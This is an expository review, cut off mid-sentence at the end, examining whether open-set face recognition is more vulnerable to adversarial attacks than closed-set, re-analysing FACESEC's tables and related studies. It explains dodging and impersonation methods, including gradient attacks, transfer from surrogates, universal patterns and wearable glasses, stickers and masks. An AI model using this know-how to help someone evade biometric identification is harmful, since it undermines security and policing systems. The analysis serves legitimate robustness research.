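# Open-Set and Closed-Set Face Recognition under Adversarial Attack

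## What separates closed-set from open-set face recognition?

Face recognition software identifies a person, or checks a claimed identity, from an image of the face. It unlocks phones, compares travellers with their passport photographs at border gates, and searches police collections of mugshots. A closed-set system chooses among a fixed list of people, all of whom appeared in its training data. An open-set system compares faces of people who were not in its training data, and in many uses it must also reject faces that match nobody on file.

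Both kinds of system now run on deep neural networks, which an attacker can fool with a small, calculated change to the image. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacked five face recognition systems in both settings and reported that the open-set ones were more vulnerable. The meaning of that finding depends on whom the network was trained on and what rule turns its scores into a decision, which the labels "closed-set" and "open-set" don't fully specify.

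### From photograph to score

Suppose a camera at an airport gate photographs a traveller. That photograph is the probe, the image on which the system must decide. A detector first finds the face and draws a box around it. In the next step, alignment, the software locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the crop until they sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a widely used network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

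The aligned crop then passes through a network that turns it into an embedding, a vector of numbers that describes the face. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, took theirs from a late layer of a network called VGG-Face, which gives 4,096 numbers per image. Training pushes photographs of one person towards the same direction in this space and photographs of different people apart, so the angle between two embeddings measures how alike the faces are. The usual similarity score is the cosine of that angle:

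s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score s is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Some papers instead use the cosine distance, d = 1 − s, which is small for similar faces.

Enrolment follows the same steps. The system stores the embedding of the new person's photograph as a template. If there are several photographs, it stores the average of their embeddings. In Günther and colleagues' closed-set tests, averaging three vectors worked better than keeping all three and taking the best match. The templates of all enrolled people form the gallery.

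A closed-set classifier has an extra layer that turns the embedding into class scores, one for each person on its list. The softmax function then converts those scores into probabilities that sum to one. To add a person, the operator has to add an output and retrain the classifier, whereas an open-set system only needs another template.

### Three decision rules

The probe is x and its embedding is f(x). Person k has template gₖ and class score zₖ(x). The threshold τ is the similarity a comparison must reach to count as a match.

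Closed-set identification takes the person with the highest class score:

identity = argmaxₖ zₖ(x)

No output stands for "none of these". If a stranger steps in front of the camera, the classifier still returns somebody from the list.

Open-set verification checks a single claim, for instance that the traveller is person k, the holder of the passport:

accept if s(f(x), gₖ) ≥ τ, otherwise reject

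Open-set identification searches the whole gallery without any claim to start from:

m = maxₖ s(f(x), gₖ); return the person who attains m if m ≥ τ, otherwise "unknown"

The table below applies all three rules to invented scores, with a threshold of 0.50. Ana, Boris and Chen are in the gallery, but Dora and Emil are not. A real classifier would produce its own class scores, but every column here uses the same scores so that the rules can be compared. For verification, each person claims the identity that gives the highest score.

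| Person in the probe | Score: Ana | Score: Boris | Score: Chen | Closed-set identification | Open-set verification | Open-set identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, clear photo | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.15 | Ana | As Ana: accept | Ana |
| Boris, blurred photo | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 | Boris | As Boris: reject | Unknown |
| Dora, a stranger | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.28 | Ana | As Ana: reject | Unknown |
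| Emil, who resembles Chen | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.56 | Chen | As Chen: accept | Chen |

The closed-set rule identifies Boris correctly despite his poor photograph, because his score of 0.41 only has to beat Chen's 0.30. Both threshold rules reject him because 0.41 is below a fixed threshold, regardless of the other scores. The same threshold also excludes Dora, whom the closed-set rule confidently misidentifies as Ana.

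### Why real systems cannot assume a closed set

Most research on face identification had used closed-set tests, in which every probe shows somebody from the gallery. Günther and colleagues objected that this assumption fails almost everywhere outside the laboratory. They give the example of airport surveillance cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist of known criminals. Nearly everyone who walks past is presumably not on the list. Some of these people are staff, who pass the cameras every day and whose faces the operator could use in training. Günther and colleagues call them "known unknowns". The passengers are "unknown unknowns", whose faces are in neither the training data nor the gallery.

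One experiment measured the difference by dividing the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs, into three groups. The 602 people with more than three images each were enrolled in the gallery. Another 1,070 people, with two or three images each, represented airport staff. One photograph of each was used in training, but none were added to the gallery. The 4,069 people with a single image represented passengers.

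When every probe showed an enrolled person, the system ranked the right name first up to 96% of the time. When strangers were included and the threshold was set so that one stranger in a hundred triggered a match, Günther and colleagues found that their preferred method identified only about 60% of the enrolled people. They calculated that at an airport whose cameras capture 100 people a minute, this means a false alarm every minute while 40% of the wanted criminals walk through. Their method converted the cosine score into a probability before applying the threshold, using the distances between each template and other people's faces. Applying a threshold to the raw cosine score worked less well with strangers present, although the two methods performed almost equally in closed-set identification.

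Networks have improved a great deal since 2017, but they still miss more enrolled people when they must also reject strangers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, tested commercial algorithms on a gallery of 12 million mugshots. The best failed to rank the right person first in roughly one search in a thousand. When the testers raised the threshold until only one stranger in a thousand produced a match, the most accurate algorithms at that setting missed 3 to 5% of the enrolled people.

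### Two meanings of "open-set"

The literature uses "open-set" in two senses. Tong and colleagues call a system open-set when the people in the test are absent from the training data. *Mitigating Domain Mismatch in Face Recognition Using Style Matching* (2021) and Günther and colleagues instead define the term by who is enrolled in the gallery. Identification is closed-set if every probe shows an enrolled person, and open-set if some probes may show people who are not enrolled.

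Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, complain that open-set face identification still "has no standard terminology or protocol". NIST refers to mated and non-mated searches, while they refer to mate-present and mate-absent probes and used in-gallery and out-of-gallery in earlier work. Papers can also mix the two meanings of "open-set" within a few paragraphs. In *RADAP*, which presents a defence against printed adversarial patches, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) first describe open-set systems as ones that accommodate people outside a predefined set of known subjects, then justify the need for such systems by the unknown people "beyond their training data".

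A face recognition test can be open with respect to training but closed with respect to the gallery. NIST keeps its test photographs away from developers, so the systems are tested on images that nobody could train on. Yet the rank-one hit rate, one of the most common figures in such tests, covers only searches for enrolled people and ignores how high the winning score was. A test of this kind includes no strangers, so the system never has to reject anyone. Tong and colleagues' description of open-set identification is also closed in this sense, because the system returns the nearest person in the gallery and has no step for rejecting a probe.

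Günther and colleagues' experiment includes the reverse case, in which the system has to reject people, but only people who appeared in its training data. One probe set mixes enrolled people with "airport staff", all of whom had supplied photographs for training the classifiers on top of the network. One of those classifiers, linear discriminant analysis, learns a projection that groups each training person's images together and moves different people apart. It rejected the airport staff well, but its performance at low false alarm rates dropped dramatically when the team replaced them with strangers. Good performance at rejecting outsiders from the training data is therefore weak evidence that a system will reject strangers.

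The claim in *FACESEC* uses "open-set" in the training sense. Its open-set experiments test face verification on people the networks had not trained on, and they involve no gallery search.

### Error rates and the threshold

A verification system can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

FMR(τ) = different-person comparisons scoring at or above τ / all different-person comparisons

FNMR(τ) = same-person comparisons scoring below τ / all same-person comparisons

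FMR is the false match rate and FNMR the false non-match rate. Many papers, *FACESEC* among them, write "false accept rate" or "false acceptance rate" for the FMR; NIST keeps that term for whole transactions. Searches of a gallery need a different pair, which Grother and colleagues define by counting searches instead of comparisons:

FPIR(N, τ) = searches for people outside the gallery that return any candidate at or above τ / all searches for people outside the gallery

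FNIR(N, R, τ) = searches for enrolled people in which the right person is outside the top R candidates or scores below τ / all searches for enrolled people

These are the false positive and false negative identification rates, and N is the number of people in the gallery. One of the ten different-person comparisons in the invented table (Emil with Chen) reaches 0.50, so the FMR is 1 in 10. But one of the two searches for strangers returned a name, so the FPIR is 1 in 2. Each search for a stranger has N chances of a false match, so FPIR tends to grow with N. Boris accounts for the other errors. With R = 1, the FNMR and the FNIR are both 1 in 2.

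Developers usually choose the FMR they can tolerate and then set the threshold from data. They compare a large number of photographs of different people and sort the scores from highest to lowest. If the target is 1 in 1,000 and there are a million comparisons, a thousand scores may pass, so the threshold goes at the thousandth highest. In the table, a target of 1 in 10 allows one score to pass. The highest score is 0.56 and the next is 0.33, so a threshold of 0.50 works. To aim for an FPIR instead, Günther and colleagues apply the same procedure to the top score from each stranger's search. In both cases, the threshold then determines the number of misses.

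The right target for false alarms depends on the use. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* suggests that a phone might reasonably accept a random stranger once in 10,000 attempts, but warns that the same rate could cause many disruptions a day at a busy airport. Tong and colleagues used 1 in 1,000. Strict targets also require a lot of data. With 1,334 photographs of familiar outsiders and 4,069 of true strangers, Günther and colleagues often could not compute a threshold for false alarm rates below 1 in 1,000.

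A threshold that suits one set of photographs may not suit another. Pangelinan and colleagues calibrated a threshold on good mugshots, at the point where the two error rates were equal, and kept it when they blurred the probes or reduced their resolution. As quality dropped, the share of enrolled people whom the system recognised as enrolled fell below 2%, but the system still rejected nearly all the strangers. Boris's blurred photograph is a mild example of this problem.

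All four rates apply only when people present themselves honestly. ISO/IEC's international standard, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), explicitly excludes people who are trying to subvert the system. An FMR of 1 in 1,000 therefore describes how often a random stranger gets through by chance. It puts no limit on how often an attacker succeeds, so researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong decision the attacker wants.

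### How an attacker changes the decision

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make the network get the image wrong. In dodging, the attacker tries to avoid being recognized as themselves, as a wanted person might when walking past a watchlist camera. In impersonation, the attacker tries to pass for a particular other person, such as the owner of a phone. Papers also call dodging "evasion", "obfuscation" or a "non-targeted" attack, and impersonation a "targeted" one. Kilany and Mahfouz consider targeted attacks more complicated because the network has to give one specific wrong answer.

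In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the target network and can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would help. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats a short loop:

1. Compute how the attacker's objective responds to each pixel.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the helpful direction.
3. Pull back any pixel that has strayed further from the original than the attack allows.

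Tong and colleagues ran this loop 40 times and changed no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, a change that is hard to see.

Real attackers seldom have access to the target network's internals. In a transfer attack, they train or download a substitute, called the surrogate, run the white-box calculation on it, and present the result to the target. This works only if the two networks share weaknesses. Attackers can also query the target repeatedly and use its responses to estimate which changes to the input help the attack. Tong and colleagues did not test query attacks because such attacks need many online attempts.

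A digital attack changes the image file and may alter every pixel, so the attacker needs some way to feed the altered file to the system. A wearable attack confines the change to an object on the face, but that change can be as conspicuous as the attacker wants. Tong and colleagues tested eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead that covered about a fifth of the image, and face masks with a grid of coloured squares. They simulated these attacks on image files without printing anything, so they call them "physically realizable". Someone wearing the glasses would face further constraints, which is why Tong and colleagues treat robustness to the simulated attack as a lower bound on robustness to the real one. An attacker who cannot make a new design for every photograph can look for a universal perturbation, a single alteration meant to work on many different face images.

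All these attacks fit into one notation. Let δ be the perturbation and M a mask that is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere, so that the altered probe is x + Mδ. A limit ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε caps the size of the change: small for a digital attack, where M is 1 everywhere, and large for a wearable one. For the closed-set classifier, let C(x) be its output probabilities, y the attacker's true identity and yₜ the target's. The loss ℓ(C(x), y) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y, so it is large when the classifier thinks y unlikely. For the open-set system, g is the attacker's own template, gₜ the target's, and d the cosine distance. Tong and colleagues' four objectives, lightly rewritten, are these:

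| Setting | Goal | What the attacker computes | When the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | Dodging | δ that maximises ℓ(C(x + Mδ), y) | Somebody else's class score overtakes the attacker's |
| Closed-set identification | Impersonation | δ that minimises ℓ(C(x + Mδ), yₜ) | The target's class score is the highest on the list |
| Open-set verification | Dodging | δ that maximises d(f(x + Mδ), g) | Similarity to the attacker's own template falls below τ |
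| Open-set verification | Impersonation | δ that minimises d(f(x + Mδ), gₜ) | Similarity to the target's template reaches τ |

A closed-set attacker makes the true name improbable or the target's name probable, while an open-set attacker moves the embedding away from one stored vector or towards another. Liu and colleagues print nearly the same four formulas but define "distance" as cosine similarity, so the maximum and minimum in their open-set rows need to be swapped. Open-set identification depends on both ranking and a threshold. A dodger succeeds if their own score falls below the threshold or someone else ranks first, while an impersonator must make the target rank first in the gallery and score above the threshold.

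Neither open-set objective includes the threshold τ, which the system's owner chose beforehand. The attack moves the embedding as far as its budget allows, and whether it succeeds depends on τ. The same altered photograph can succeed at one threshold and fail at another, so an open-set attack success rate means little without the false match rate at the threshold used.

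## What did the study behind the claim measure?

In *FACESEC*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021, Tong and colleagues mainly wanted to create a standard procedure for testing how well face recognition systems withstand attack. They varied the kind of change to the image, the attacker's knowledge of the target, the attacker's goal, and the number of photographs on which a single change had to work. The claim about open-set systems was a by-product of this work and came from comparing separate closed-set and open-set experiments.

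Tong and colleagues write in the abstract that open-set systems "are more vulnerable than closed-set systems under different types of attacks". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they base the claim on attackers who know nothing about the target and write that "nearly all" types of attack tended to transfer more easily between open-set systems. In an appendix, they extend the claim to universal attacks. They left the finding out of their conference slides, which focus on what attackers gain from knowing a network's architecture and on the weaknesses of a defence.

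### Two experiments with different people

For the open-set systems, the team used five public networks as downloaded. VGGFace and FaceNet were trained on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, with a penalty unless the matching pair ended up closer together than the mismatched photographs. ArcFace18, ArcFace50 and ArcFace101 were trained to keep an angular margin between different people's embeddings. These three were all trained on the MS-Celeb-1M collection and differ mainly in their number of layers.

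Tong and colleagues built their closed-set systems from the same five networks. They gave each network a new final layer with 100 outputs and trained it further on photographs of 100 people from VGGFace2, another public collection. For each person, they used 150 photographs for training, 30 for validation and one for testing. For the open-set tests, they used frontal photographs of 100 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with a second photograph of each person as the gallery.

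| | Closed-set experiment | Open-set experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choose one of 100 names | Accept or reject one claimed identity |
| Test photographs | 100 from VGGFace2, one per person | 100 from LFW, one per person |
| What the system has of each person | 150 training photographs | 1 gallery photograph |
| Network | Public network, retrained on the 100 people | Public network, unchanged |
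| A dodging attack succeeds if | Any of the other 99 names wins | Similarity to the person's own gallery photograph misses the threshold |

The team set the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, but did not report the threshold's value for each network or the comparisons they used to derive it.

The study ran four attacks in both settings. The digital attack uses projected gradient descent to add faint noise to the whole image. The other three put a pattern on eyeglass frames, stickers or face masks. For these, the attacker could use any colour inside the permitted area and had 200 steps to find a good pattern, compared with 40 for the digital noise. The mask pattern is coarser than the other two because cloth cannot hold fine detail. It starts as a grid of 8 by 16 colours, which the software stretches to 80 by 160 pixels and then bends to fit the face. Each coloured square is about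 10 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

### Dodging an unknown system

The central evidence concerns dodging by an attacker with "zero knowledge", who has access to neither the target's architecture nor its training data and so has to rely on attacks built on surrogate models transferring to the target. For open-set systems, Tong and colleagues' main table covers only VGGFace and FaceNet. Those results are shown below next to the closed-set ones. Each experiment used 100 test photographs, so every percentage is also a count of photographs.

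| Network | Attack | Closed-set success (%) | Open-set success (%) | Open minus closed, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | Stickers | 5 | 56 | +51 (40 to 62) |
| VGGFace | Eyeglasses | 23 | 79 | +56 (45 to 67) |
| VGGFace | Face mask | 26 | 67 | +41 (28 to 54) |
| VGGFace | Digital noise | 40 | 26 | −14 (−27 to −1) |
| FaceNet | Stickers | 1 | 13 | +12 (5 to 19) |
| FaceNet | Eyeglasses | 13 | 54 | +41 (29 to 53) |
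| FaceNet | Face mask | 30 | 62 | +32 (19 to 45) |
| FaceNet | Digital noise | 83 | 55 | −28 (−40 to −16) |

The published open-set table lists stickers before eyeglasses, and the closed-set table lists eyeglasses first, so the two attacks are easy to mix up. The separate results grids for each attack in the appendix confirm the order used here.

Tong and colleagues give no margins of error. The intervals above treat the photographs as independent draws, with closed-set success rate p₁ and open-set success rate p₂:

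margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100 )

For stickers on VGGFace, p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.56, so the difference is 51 points, with a margin of error of about 11. All six differences for wearable attacks are too large to be explained by chance, although the true difference for stickers on FaceNet could be as small as 5 points. Digital noise worked better against the closed-set systems. That difference is barely larger than the margin of error on VGGFace but substantial on FaceNet.

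### Four surrogates against one

The closed-set and open-set attackers had different tools. When the target's architecture was unknown, Tong and colleagues used an ensemble attack, which combined the outputs of surrogates built on the other four architectures and attacked them together. An attack that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another. The researchers also used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next and keeps the attack from depending on a quirk of one surrogate.

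Tong and colleagues describe the ensemble as their general method. The closed-set results follow it, but the open-set results appear not to. Grids in the appendix give the success rate of attacks that use each open-set network alone as the surrogate against every other. All eight open-set figures in the main table are identical to entries in those grids. The VGGFace results match attacks computed on FaceNet alone, and the FaceNet results match attacks computed on VGGFace alone. The open-set attacker therefore seems to have had one surrogate, compared with four for the closed-set attacker.

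Using an ensemble of surrogates instead of a single one makes digital noise much more effective. In a separate closed-set test, the attacker knew the target's training data but not its architecture. Noise computed on the best single surrogate fooled VGGFace 16% of the time and FaceNet 52%. With the ensemble, those rates rose to 51% and 83%. In one case, a zero-knowledge attacker with an ensemble succeeded with 87% of photographs, while an attacker who knew that the target was ArcFace50 and used a single surrogate of that type succeeded with 81%. The ensemble improved wearable attacks much less and sticker attacks hardly at all.

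A fairer comparison uses one surrogate on each side. For each target, the next table shows the best result from any one of the other four networks. Each cell gives the closed-set success rate before the slash and the open-set rate after it.

| Target | Digital noise (%) | Eyeglasses (%) | Stickers (%) | Face mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 16 / 26 | 22 / 79 | 2 / 56 | 26 / 70 |
| FaceNet | 52 / 55 | 9 / 54 | 0 / 13 | 38 / 62 |
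| ArcFace18 | 51 / 57 | 3 / 29 | 0 / 29 | 33 / 56 |
| ArcFace50 | 55 / 59 | 5 / 28 | 0 / 27 | 34 / 72 |
| ArcFace101 | 39 / 58 | 3 / 23 | 1 / 13 | 34 / 69 |

Now the open-set figure is higher in all 20 cells. For digital noise, only the gap on ArcFace101 exceeds the sampling error, so the two settings look about equally vulnerable to it. The closed-set systems' apparent weakness in the main comparison therefore probably came from the ensemble. The gaps for wearable attacks all exceed the sampling error. A better-informed open-set attacker probably doesn't explain them, because the closed-set surrogates had learned from the same photographs as their targets, while among these open-set networks only the three ArcFace models shared training data.

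The open-set version of VGGFace was an outlier, failing against eyeglass attacks 79% of the time, compared with 23% to 29% for the ArcFace networks. In the same appendix, Tong and colleagues say that most eyeglass and sticker attacks transfer rather poorly between open-set systems, succeeding only about 20% of the time. Readers who see only the main table, where VGGFace is one of two open-set systems, will get a higher figure.

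### The same architecture with other training data

The appendix also includes a sixth open-set network, FaceNet+. It has the same architecture as FaceNet but learned from VGGFace2, whereas FaceNet learned from a collection called CASIA-WebFace. Attacks computed on VGGFace had these results:

| Target | Eyeglasses (%) | Stickers (%) | Face mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set FaceNet | 54 | 13 | 62 |
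| Open-set FaceNet+ | 26 | 2 | 34 |
| Closed-set FaceNet, best single surrogate | 9 | 0 | 38 |

FaceNet and FaceNet+ are both open-set networks that decide using a threshold set for the same false match rate, but the change in training data roughly halved the success of eyeglasses and masks and nearly eliminated that of stickers. Against FaceNet+, only eyeglasses still show a clear gap between open-set and closed-set recognition. The case for the claim would have looked much weaker if the main table had featured FaceNet+ instead of FaceNet.

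The attacker can also use FaceNet+ as the surrogate, which means knowing the target's architecture but not its training data. This is one of the intermediate levels of knowledge that Tong and colleagues tested on closed-set systems, where knowing the architecture helped the attacker far more than knowing the training data. The success rate of stickers against closed-set FaceNet stayed at 1% when the attacker learned the training data, but rose to 92% when the attacker learned the architecture instead.

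At this level the comparison between settings reverses. Attacks on open-set FaceNet, computed on FaceNet+, succeeded 94% of the time with digital noise, 61% with eyeglasses, 15% with stickers and 63% with masks. The closed-set figures are 100%, 90%, 92% and 83%. Tong and colleagues do not remark on this reversal, and it may not be due to the closed-set setting itself. They started each closed-set network from the downloaded weights of its open-set counterpart. If they built the surrogates in the same way, an attacker who knew the architecture also had the target's starting weights. FaceNet and FaceNet+ were trained separately, without shared starting weights. The reversal shows how much the comparison depends on the relation between surrogate and target, which is independent of whether the system has a fixed list of people.

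### One pattern for many faces

Universal attacks avoid the problem of unequal surrogates because the attacker has full knowledge of the target in both settings. When such an attacker could design a separate pattern for each photograph, dodging succeeded at least 91% of the time against every system, leaving no meaningful difference between the settings. A difference appeared only when several people had to share a pattern.

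To find a shared pattern, Tong and colleagues solve a max-min problem over a batch of N photographs. For closed-set dodging it reads:

maximise over δ: min { ℓ(C(xᵢ + Mδ), yᵢ) for i = 1, …, N }

At each step, the software finds the photograph in which the system still recognises the person most confidently and adjusts the pattern to hide that person better. The open-set version replaces the loss ℓ with the distance between each altered photograph and the same person's gallery photograph.

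With 20 faces per pattern, the dodging success rates were as follows, again with closed-set first and open-set after the slash.

| Target | Digital noise (%) | Eyeglasses (%) | Stickers (%) | Face mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 15 / 53 | 23 / 100 | 9 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
| FaceNet | 21 / 2 | 62 / 100 | 61 / 90 | 91 / 98 |
| ArcFace18 | 8 / 46 | 8 / 67 | 0 / 99 | 67 / 92 |
| ArcFace50 | 5 / 47 | 7 / 62 | 0 / 0 | 72 / 94 |
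| ArcFace101 | 3 / 41 | 2 / 65 | 0 / 97 | 67 / 100 |

The open-set rate is higher in 18 of the 20 cells, often by a large margin. One exception is the tie at zero for stickers on ArcFace50. That zero seems more likely to be a misprint or a failed run than real resistance, because the same attack succeeded on every photograph with batches of 5 and 10, and with batches of 20 it reached 99% and 97% on the two related networks.

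The other exception is digital noise on FaceNet, where the open-set rate dropped from 100% for individual patterns to 2% with batches of 5, and stayed at 2% for batches of 10 and 20. The rate did not change as the task got harder, which suggests that the calculation failed to find a working pattern at all. Digital noise had only 40 steps, so in a batch of 20 the software worked on each photograph about twice on average.

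The gap grows with batch size. With 5 faces per pattern, the open-set rate was higher in 11 of the 20 cells and tied with the closed-set rate in 4. The closed-set rate was higher in the other 5, including digital noise on ArcFace101 (91% closed, 68% open). With 10 faces per pattern, the open-set rate was higher in 17 cells. Tong and colleagues write that open-set systems are more fragile to universal perturbations "of all types", which fits the results for larger batches better than those for smaller ones.

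These percentages carry less information than the earlier ones, although both come from 100 photographs. Each pattern covers a batch of 20 photographs, so each percentage is based on only five patterns, and the 20 results from one pattern tend to succeed or fail together. Still, differences such as 0% against 97% are very unlikely to arise by chance, even with five patterns, and they recur across networks.

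### Passing for somebody else

For impersonation, each closed-set attacker had to pass for the next person on the list of 100. Each open-set attacker had to match the gallery photograph of a randomly chosen other person from LFW. Errors the system would have made without an attack add little to the impersonation results, because it rarely mistakes someone for one particular stranger.

With full knowledge of the target, the success rates were these:

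| Target | Digital noise (%) | Eyeglasses (%) | Stickers (%) | Face mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 100 / 100 | 95 / 93 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 92 |
| FaceNet | 100 / 100 | 99 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 87 |
| ArcFace18 | 100 / 100 | 89 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 77 / 99 |
| ArcFace50 | 87 / 100 | 67 / 100 | 58 / 100 | 60 / 91 |
| ArcFace101 | 96 / 100 | 58 / 100 | 50 / 100 | 73 / 98 |

The claim holds clearly for the two deeper ArcFace networks. Sticker attacks succeeded half the time against closed-set ArcFace101 and every time against its open-set version. VGGFace and FaceNet don't follow this pattern, and masks did slightly better against their closed-set versions.

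Attackers without knowledge of the target rarely succeeded with wearable patterns. Their success rate was at most 2% in the closed-set experiments. The single-surrogate attacks on open-set systems in Tong and colleagues' grids succeeded 4% to 12% of the time on ArcFace18, but no more than 5% on any other network. The large gap in wearable attacks therefore concerns people who want to avoid recognition, and is not evidence that a stranger could unlock somebody's phone with printed glasses designed on another network.

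Digital noise transferred better. Impersonation with noise computed on VGGFace succeeded against open-set FaceNet 64% of the time, compared with 23% for the closed-set version, even though the closed-set attacker had the ensemble. With FaceNet as surrogate and VGGFace as target, the rates were 21% for open-set and 11% for closed-set. On the three ArcFace networks, noise from either surrogate succeeded 17% to 47% of the time in the open-set tests, compared with 13% to 18% for the closed-set ensemble. The digital noise results therefore support the claim for impersonation, although this is the one attack that seems to contradict it for dodging.

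### What else could explain the gap

Tong and colleagues define the success of a dodging attack as 1 minus accuracy, so a photograph that the system already rejects unaltered counts as a successful attack. They do not report how often this happened. A strict threshold can cause many such misses without any attack. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) describes an ArcFace network that identified 90% of people in a difficult test when it never had to reject anyone, but only about 35% when the threshold let through one stranger in a thousand.

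LFW's frontal portraits are much easier to recognise. In *FACESEC*, the least successful dodging attack succeeded 15% of the time on open-set VGGFace and 2% of the time on FaceNet. Unless the attacks sometimes helped the systems recognise people, the error rates on unaltered photographs cannot have been higher than that. Subtracting the full 15 points from the open-set VGGFace results would leave 41% for stickers, 64% for eyeglasses and 52% for masks. These are all far above the closed-set figures, so errors on unaltered photographs may widen the gap between open-set and closed-set results but cannot account for it.

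The effect of covering the face is harder to rule out. A sticker or mask hides part of the face whatever its pattern, and the experiments include no plain stickers or masks for comparison. On open-set VGGFace, stickers made using five different surrogates succeeded between 48% and 56% of the time, while digital noise from the same surrogates succeeded between 15% and 50% of the time. If the stickers worked mainly because of their calculated patterns, the choice of surrogate would probably have mattered more. Covering a fifth of the image may well have been enough to push many of VGGFace's scores below the threshold.

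That explanation does not account for the universal attacks. On open-set ArcFace101, stickers designed on other networks succeeded at most 13% of the time, while those designed on ArcFace101 itself succeeded 97% of the time, even with 20 people sharing a pattern. The stickers covered the same part of the face in both cases, so most of the successes must have been due to the pattern.

The two "zero-knowledge" attackers also knew different things, and it is unclear which had the greater advantage. In the closed-set experiment, the surrogates had to output the same 100 names as the target, so the attacker trained them on other photographs of the same 100 people. The open-set attacker did not need that list of names but did have the exact gallery photograph that the system would use for comparison, because the attack calculates distance from that photograph. Someone trying to evade a camera might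 well have a copy of their own passport picture, but they are less likely to know which mugshot the police have stored.

A closed-set network trained on 150 photographs of a person has examples from many angles, in many kinds of light, and perhaps with glasses, while the open-set system has only one photograph. An attacked photograph may differ greatly from that one and still resemble some of the 150. *FACESEC* did not test an open-set system with several gallery photographs of each person, which might have done better, or a closed-set classifier with one training photograph per person, which might have done worse. The people also came from different collections, so any difference in difficulty between VGGFace2 and LFW would affect the comparison.

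The open-set tests may not have fully separated the people used in training from those used in testing, which is their defining feature. Tong and colleagues write that open-set tasks "usually" have no people in common between the two. They do not describe removing people from LFW who also appear in the networks' training collections, and all of these collections contain photographs of public figures.

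The data support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. A public network that verified people from a single photograph, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, was easier to dodge with wearable patterns than the same network retrained to choose among 100 people with 150 photographs each. This was true of all five networks when the attacker worked from another network, and of nearly all the combinations in which 20 people shared a pattern. The size of the gap varied greatly with the network and its training data. Because the decision rule, the retraining, the people and the number of photographs all changed together, the experiments cannot show that any one of them caused the gap, least of all that the people's absence from training did.

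### The claim in later work

Later citations can omit these conditions. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) repeats that open-set systems are more vulnerable and includes digital attacks in that claim, but doesn't mention that *FACESEC*'s main comparison found the opposite for digital dodging. The survey then concludes that closed-set recognition is the "easier" problem and recommends that companies with a fixed list of people, such as politicians in the news or Chinese entertainment stars, train a classifier on that list. This may be good advice for accuracy, but *FACESEC* measured resistance to attack, and a system that handles ordinary photographs easily can still fail when somebody tampers with them.

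The defence study *RADAP* comes closer to a second test, because Liu and colleagues also attacked both kinds of system and used much the same data. They used 100 people from VGGFace2 for the closed-set tests, and LFW for open-set verification at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. They reported no undefended results for the open-set systems, but they tested two simple image filters in both settings: JPEG compression and a filter that smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Both can weaken an adversarial pattern, and neither needs training on the people in the test.

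The open-set systems resisted the attacks better on two architectures, IResNet50 (the one behind ArcFace50) and the newer Swin-T. They did better in all 20 comparisons on these architectures, across both filters and five patch shapes. With JPEG compression, an open-set IResNet50 still accepted 74% of genuine pairs when the attacker wore stickers, while the closed-set version named only 32% of people correctly. For eyeglasses, the figures were 49% and 24% on IResNet50, and 91% and 44% on Swin-T. Results were mixed on MobileFaceNet, a small network meant for phones. With JPEG compression and eyeglasses, its closed-set version was right 30% of the time and its open-set versions less than 9%.

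Liu and colleagues did not design these tests to compare open-set and closed-set systems, and the tests share many of *FACESEC*'s confounds. The open-set networks were trained on MS-Celeb-1M and the closed-set ones on a small subset of VGGFace2, and the attacked images passed through a filter before reaching the network. But if open-set systems were inherently easier to dodge, we would not expect the order of the two settings to reverse so completely on two of the three architectures.

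## Do comparisons on the same network show the same gap?

*FACESEC* and *RADAP* each compared networks that differed in both training and decision rule. A more direct test keeps the same network and changes only the rule that turns its scores into a decision. Researchers at the University of Colorado ran such a test on faces in 2016 and another on photographs of objects in 2017. A group led by Guangke Chen ran similar tests on voices between 2019 and 2022.

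### One face network, three ways to decide

In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) attacked VGG Face, a network trained on 1.8 million photographs to identify 2,622 people. They attacked it first as an ordinary classifier, then as an open-set system, which ignores the class scores and compares the embedding from a late layer with a stored template. One version of the open-set system used cosine distance for this comparison, and another used Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

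Each template was the average of up to 50 photographs that the network had not trained on. The team used more than 341 million comparisons between different people to set the thresholds for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. At its threshold, the cosine system accepts any embedding within about 32 degrees of the template.

Unlike in *FACESEC*, the people stay the same in every test, and the threshold systems have dozens of photographs of each person instead of one.

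The attack, called LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis), pulls the embedding of the attacker's photograph towards a chosen point t, usually somebody's template. It relies on the gradient

η(x) = ∇ₓ ½‖t − f(x)‖²

which describes how the squared distance between the embedding f(x) and t responds to each pixel. The software repeats this loop:

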